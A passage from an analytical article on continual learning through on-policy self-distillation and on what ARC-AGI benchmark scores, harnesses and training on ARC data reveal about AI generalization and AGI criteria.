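VoiceRank lists two remedies from the interview without attributing them to a speaker. One is to freeze expert layers, so that further training cannot change the parts of the network that hold an established skill. The other is a "Docker-for-models", named after Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Developers could then add or swap skills like software components.

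Freezing layers protects a skill, but it is hard to reconcile with Berman's wish for one logic that serves every subject. If the coding layers contain their own version of logic, then once they are frozen, nothing the model later learns about reasoning from chemistry can improve that version.

### A model as its own teacher

In early 2026 Berman told Roko's Basilisk that much of AI's recent progress came from on-policy learning, in which models learn from their own reasoning. He singled out on-policy self-distillation. He joined humans& partly because of conversations about it with the company's chief executive.

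In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to each possible next token. In self-distillation, the two are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains extra information, such as a worked solution or a user's complaint. "On-policy" means the student trains on answers it generated itself, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes, which an expert's answers would rarely contain.

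*Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, 2026) illustrates the idea with an example. A user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the user replies, "Don't include n." The teacher, with the question and this reply in its prompt, goes through the student's answer token by token. After `n`, the student might have given `+` a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 10%, while the teacher reverses these probabilities. Training moves the student toward the teacher at that token and barely changes the parts on which they agree, whereas GRPO would have penalized the whole answer.

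The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between student and teacher:

```
L(θ) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )
     = average of log [ π_θ(y | x) / π(y | x, c) ]
       over answers y that the student writes
```

Here x is the question, c is the extra information, π_θ is the student and π is the teacher. The divergence is zero when the two agree completely. For the token after `n` it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76.

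This makes the verifier problem less limiting, because a good example or a useful complaint can replace an automatic score. Hübotter describes training on 14,000 real chatbot conversations in which the user's next message served as the feedback. But somebody still has to supply the extra information, and it has to be right.

### Trials of self-distillation

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) provides evidence for this method. The researchers trained a model with seven billion weights in turn on chemistry questions, using software tools, and medical questions, and gave the teacher an expert's answer to each question. The model kept each skill as it learned the next. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy the expert answers directly, each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

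Self-distillation was also better than fine-tuning at adding facts. After training on articles about natural disasters of 2025, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. The method needs a capable model, because the teacher relies on the model's ability to use the example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. Self-distillation took about four times as long to train as fine-tuning.

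Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning but not with RL, which also tends to cause less forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) compares self-distillation with GRPO, an RL method. After training on coding problems, self-distillation scored 48.8% on coding and GRPO scored 41.2%. Self-distillation also averaged slightly higher on tests of other abilities, at 42.4 against 41.8. But this was a single round of training on one subject.

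*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tested the same method over a longer sequence, training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The model learned faster at first with self-distillation, which raised its mathematics score from 32.71% to 56.42%, compared with 44.67% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.38% and its tool-use score was 9.93%, down from 48.90% in the starting model. A version with a rapidly updated teacher collapsed to almost zero after the third subject. The model trained with GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

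The two comparisons with GRPO contradict each other less than they seem to. When Wang and colleagues trained on coding alone, self-distillation with a fixed teacher beat GRPO on six of the eight tests from other subjects. The serious damage came when they trained on several subjects in succession, which continual learning has to handle.

They attribute this to the teacher, which pushes the student to change more than the task requires. Suppose a model gives two correct solutions, A and B, a probability of 20% each, and a wrong one 60%. The smallest change that makes it right 80% of the time raises A and B to 40% each, a KL divergence of 0.33 from the original model. A teacher that has seen solution A might instead pull the student to 75% for A and 5% for B. The student is right just as often, but the divergence is 0.70. Wang and colleagues prove that a teacher's target can never be closer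 to the original model than the smallest change with the same success rate. They also found that self-distillation altered the weights more than GRPO did.

Partial remedies exist. After training a model on mathematics alone, Wang and colleagues kept only half of the change in the weights, and only its strongest components. This raised the logic score from 74.50% to 79.38%, close to its original 81.62%, but lowered the mathematics score from 56.42% to 50.21%. The follow-up *iSDFT* (September 2026) limits how far the student moves toward the teacher.

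The other July study concerns reasoning models, the kind Berman most wants to improve. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five of them on mathematics problems, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt, and tested them on three competitions. All five got worse, with the smallest model falling from 37.2% to 30.8% and another only from 61.2% to 60.4%. Scores fell mainly when the models could write at length, and under tight length limits they did as well as before or better.

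Kaur and colleagues checked whether the drop came from using much shorter answers in training than in testing. They trained the smallest model with a larger teacher under the same length limit. Its score rose to 39.2% when the teacher's prompt contained only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the prompt also contained the solution, so the solution itself does harm. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need for words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders, so it gives them low probabilities even in answers that turn out right. With the solution in the larger teacher's prompt, the student's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens. Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have proved that this causes the lower scores.

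This result is awkward for Berman, who complained that reasoning models confidently repeat obvious errors. In this case, the training he favors made them less likely to stop and check. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage.

Kaur and colleagues did not test continual learning, and the effect may depend on what the model has left to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one reasoning model on the medical questions, and its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% while its answers became only slightly shorter. That model came from the same OLMo family as the one that lost the least in the July study. Medical training may have given it knowledge it lacked, whereas the mathematics problems mostly exercised a skill that reasoning models already have.

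## What ARC scores do and do not show

In 2024 Berman called ARC the most important benchmark available because it exposed how badly LLMs generalize. In 2025 he wrote that it was still the most important, but that models were getting better fast. He thought solving it would be a great step but not necessarily AGI, because ARC answers are so easy to check.

He went further in his early 2026 interview with Roko's Basilisk, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create a benchmark that people can solve and AI cannot. Such benchmarks, he said, were still easy to design. He also called ARC harder to optimize for than many other tests, which developers can turn into practice environments for RL and gradually improve on. He thought it "quite plausible" that systems would look much closer to general intelligence within five to ten years. He does not seem to have commented publicly on ARC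 since, so his view of the 2026 results is unknown.

### Two ideas of AGI

Berman's criterion closely resembles Chollet's from December 2024. As Chollet and colleagues quote it, AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Taken literally, Berman's wording sets a higher bar because it also covers tasks that only experts can do.

Chollet's formal definition, from 2019, describes AGI as a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves problems that nobody designed or trained it for. If two programs become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, but a test of their final skill cannot distinguish them. To detect the difference, a benchmark has to limit how much experience a program gets, which ARC does by giving only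 a few examples of each rule.

The grid puzzles do not limit how much computation a solver can use. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of research on the test, argues that ARC would not be an interesting benchmark without efficiency as an explicit goal, because more computation at answer time already brings predictable, though diminishing, returns. For example, in Chollet's December 2024 announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, an average gain of about 1.6 points per doubling. The ARC Prize Foundation's website therefore plots scores against cost, and its *Leaderboard* describes a competition budget of $50 for 120 puzzles.

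### What search adds to a score

The same model can get very different scores depending on the program around it. In 2024, ARC Prize listed several models run without search, and builders later published their own comparisons. The program from Poetiq, an AI company, writes code for each puzzle, runs it and repairs the errors.

| Model | Test | Model alone | With search | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
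| GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | Greenblatt, 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1 | 14% | 53.6% | Berman, 2024 |
| Grok-4 | ARC-AGI-2 | about 16% | 29.4% | Berman, 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | Poetiq, 2025 |
| Kimi K2.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 12.1% | 34.0% | Imbue, 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 34.0% | 61.4% | Imbue, 2026 |

The 2024 figures exaggerate the effect slightly, because the models alone had one attempt per puzzle and Berman's program submitted two.

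These programs don't change the model's weights, so they can only find a rule that the model sometimes produces. The higher score, 53.6%, is therefore closer to the best Sonnet can do on ARC puzzles, and the lower score, 14%, is closer to what it does reliably. The lower score is the better guide to how Sonnet would do on an unfamiliar problem, unless the problem comes with solved examples to check guesses against.

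The distinction has become less clear since 2024, because reasoning models do some of the searching themselves. A "model alone" may now propose a rule, test it and start again many times before it answers. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

Newer models have also quickly overtaken the search programs at lower cost. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, at $2.20 a puzzle, less than three months after Berman's program reached 29.4% at about $30. Search still helped the newer models, but it was expensive. Poetiq's search program added 23 points and raised the cost of a puzzle from $0.81 to $31. In February 2026, Imbue reported 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro for $8.71 a puzzle.

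### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over harnesses

By then ARC Prize was preparing a different kind of test, which its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced on 25 March. The test consists of hundreds of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goals, so a player has to try moves to find out what they do and what counts as winning. At each step a model receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions.

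The score reflects Chollet's idea of efficiency by comparing, for each level, the number of actions the model takes with the number that people needed on their first try. A score of 100% means the model completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

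Models did very badly at first. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 0.51% in March and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July. Someone who shares Berman's view of ARC would see these scores as strong evidence of weak generalization.

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that prompts the model, stores its notes and passes on its actions. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it grows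 too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

The gap was more obvious with the next model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores on games the foundation does not publish. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves its reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

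The case for counting the higher score is that the adapter contains no information about the games. It only restores the memory Astra has in ordinary use, and a person who forgot their plans after each move would play badly too. OpenAI points out that it uses these settings both to train its models and in its own products.

Constantin (2026) states the opposing view in her headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. There are good reasons to prefer a common harness, which makes companies' models easier to compare and exposes weaknesses that a tailored setup could hide. Choosing what to write down is also part of learning an unfamiliar game. Astra's standard score fell from 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting to 38.6% at medium, while its adapter score stayed above 98% at both. It seems to have understood the games well enough but kept poor notes at lower effort.

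The headline goes too far, though. If the harness were responsible for the result, Sol should have scored close to 99.9% with reasoning and compaction switched on, but it scored only 38.3%. And that score is from the public games, where Sol did better than on the unpublished ones. Most of the improvement from Sol to Astra must therefore come from Astra itself.

The objection is stronger against harnesses that people build for these games. Schema, by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 98.98% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35%. Games that scored below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or setting, and the better score counted. By the end of July, ARC Prize listed several other custom harnesses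 at 99% or more. People supplied these systems with a general strategy for understanding an unfamiliar game, which is a large part of what the test is meant to measure.

Engineers had to build this strategy into a harness in July, but by September Astra did much of it without being told to. ARC Prize observed that the model turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them and plan.

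Both scores remain useful because the choice of harness can change which model looks best. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. The adapter scores matter more to a buyer who wants an assistant for long tasks, because testing with an adapter is closer to how people use these systems.

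### Can developers train for ARC?

Berman's claim that ARC resists optimization is partly right, because a model cannot pass by memorizing answers to the public puzzles. But a program can check ARC answers, which makes the puzzles suitable for RL. A developer can train a model on the public puzzles and generate endless new ones in the same style. Berman had himself given ARC's checkable answers as a reason why solving it might not amount to AGI.

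Developers were already doing this before the interview. OpenAI trained the December 2024 o3 model on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ARC Prize intended for training. The team that won the 2025 competition, with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on artificial puzzles, according to Chollet and colleagues.

The foundation had also found signs that commercial models had been trained on ARC material. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The foundation concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. It described a new form of overfitting, in which a model does well on hidden puzzles because they resemble public ones, even if no hidden puzzles have leaked. The foundation could not tell whether this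 was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) makes the stronger accusation that laboratories tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. It cites Poetiq's observation that many models do much worse on unpublished puzzles than on public ones. In 2024, Sonnet scored 21% on public puzzles and 14% on unpublished ones, and Berman's program scored 58.5% and 53.6%, but Greenblatt's scored 42% and 43%. A drop alone cannot establish contamination, because the unpublished puzzles may be harder.

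Small specialized systems are better evidence that one can train for ARC. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only seven million weights, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, about three times Sonnet's score on its own. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights and no pretraining scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, more than Berman's program did with Grok-4. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. These systems can't write an email or add up a bill. A middling ARC score therefore does not require general reasoning, and the same score can mean different things for a specialized network and a general model.

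ARC scores from small networks do show something about efficiency. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on roughly 1,000 puzzles. He argues that ARC remains unsolved as a test of learning from little data. His claim holds only if we exclude LLMs and systems that use many artificial puzzles, since both learn from far more data than his network did.

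*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the 2026 competition that was built on an open LLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and ran without internet access. On ARC-AGI-2, independent agents write and test programs, and a refiner inspects and revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The software records the agents' attempts in a form suitable for RL, and one of the submissions chosen for each contest used weights trained that way. The best entries scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3.

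So ARC can serve as an RL environment, contrary to the simplest reading of Berman's remark. It is less clear how much RL contributed, because Frieder credits many design and training choices together. This fits a milder version of Berman's claim, that RL alone does not get a model to a top score on ARC as easily as it does on other tests.

The final results show that little of the grid puzzles' original difficulty remains. Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24.03%, and Faisal counts four teams above the 85% required for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from hidden puzzles. The winning programs run offline, so they could not call the strongest commercial model. They could still benefit from any ARC material in the open models' training data, so the result does not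 show how much of the gain came from better general reasoning and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 scores are somewhat better evidence of generalization, because the format was new and the hidden games differ more from one another than colour grids do. But the public games were available from March, and OpenAI had studied them closely by July. The best competition entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and no one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

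### Whether the gap has closed

ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but did not call the model AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. The foundation now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Whether Astra is as efficient as people on these games depends on the measure. It used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, but people use far less energy. The foundation estimates that the electricity needed to run a tester's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. A fairer comparison would use wages. At $20 an hour, a 90-minute session of nine games costs about $3.30 a game. Astra's cheaper and better run would cost about $19 a game even if its total cost were divided by a thousand games, which is more than ARC-AGI-3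 contains.

Berman's own criterion has no such requirement, and the result of applying it can change quickly. Launch scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 confirmed his claim that it was still easy to design tasks on which people beat AI. But the foundation spent at least nine months building the test, and Astra reached 99.9% a little over five months after the test's release. Such tasks are getting harder to design, or at least AI is catching up on them sooner.

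ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize aims to launch in the first quarter of 2027, may not meet Chollet's version of the criterion. Faisal describes its target as the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones, and inventing something new is not easy for regular people. If ordinary testers also struggle with ARC-AGI-4, a model's failure on it would not count against AGI in Chollet's 2024 sense. It could still count by Berman's wording if some people can do the tasks.

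Berman's five-to-ten-year forecast ends between 2031 and 2036. That looks slow given how quickly systems have progressed on ARC-AGI-3, but he predicted only systems that "look much closer" to general intelligence and gave no threshold for deciding when the forecast has come true. His criterion for AGI itself is much stricter, since it covers every task anyone might devise, including long, open-ended work that no ARC test has measured so far.
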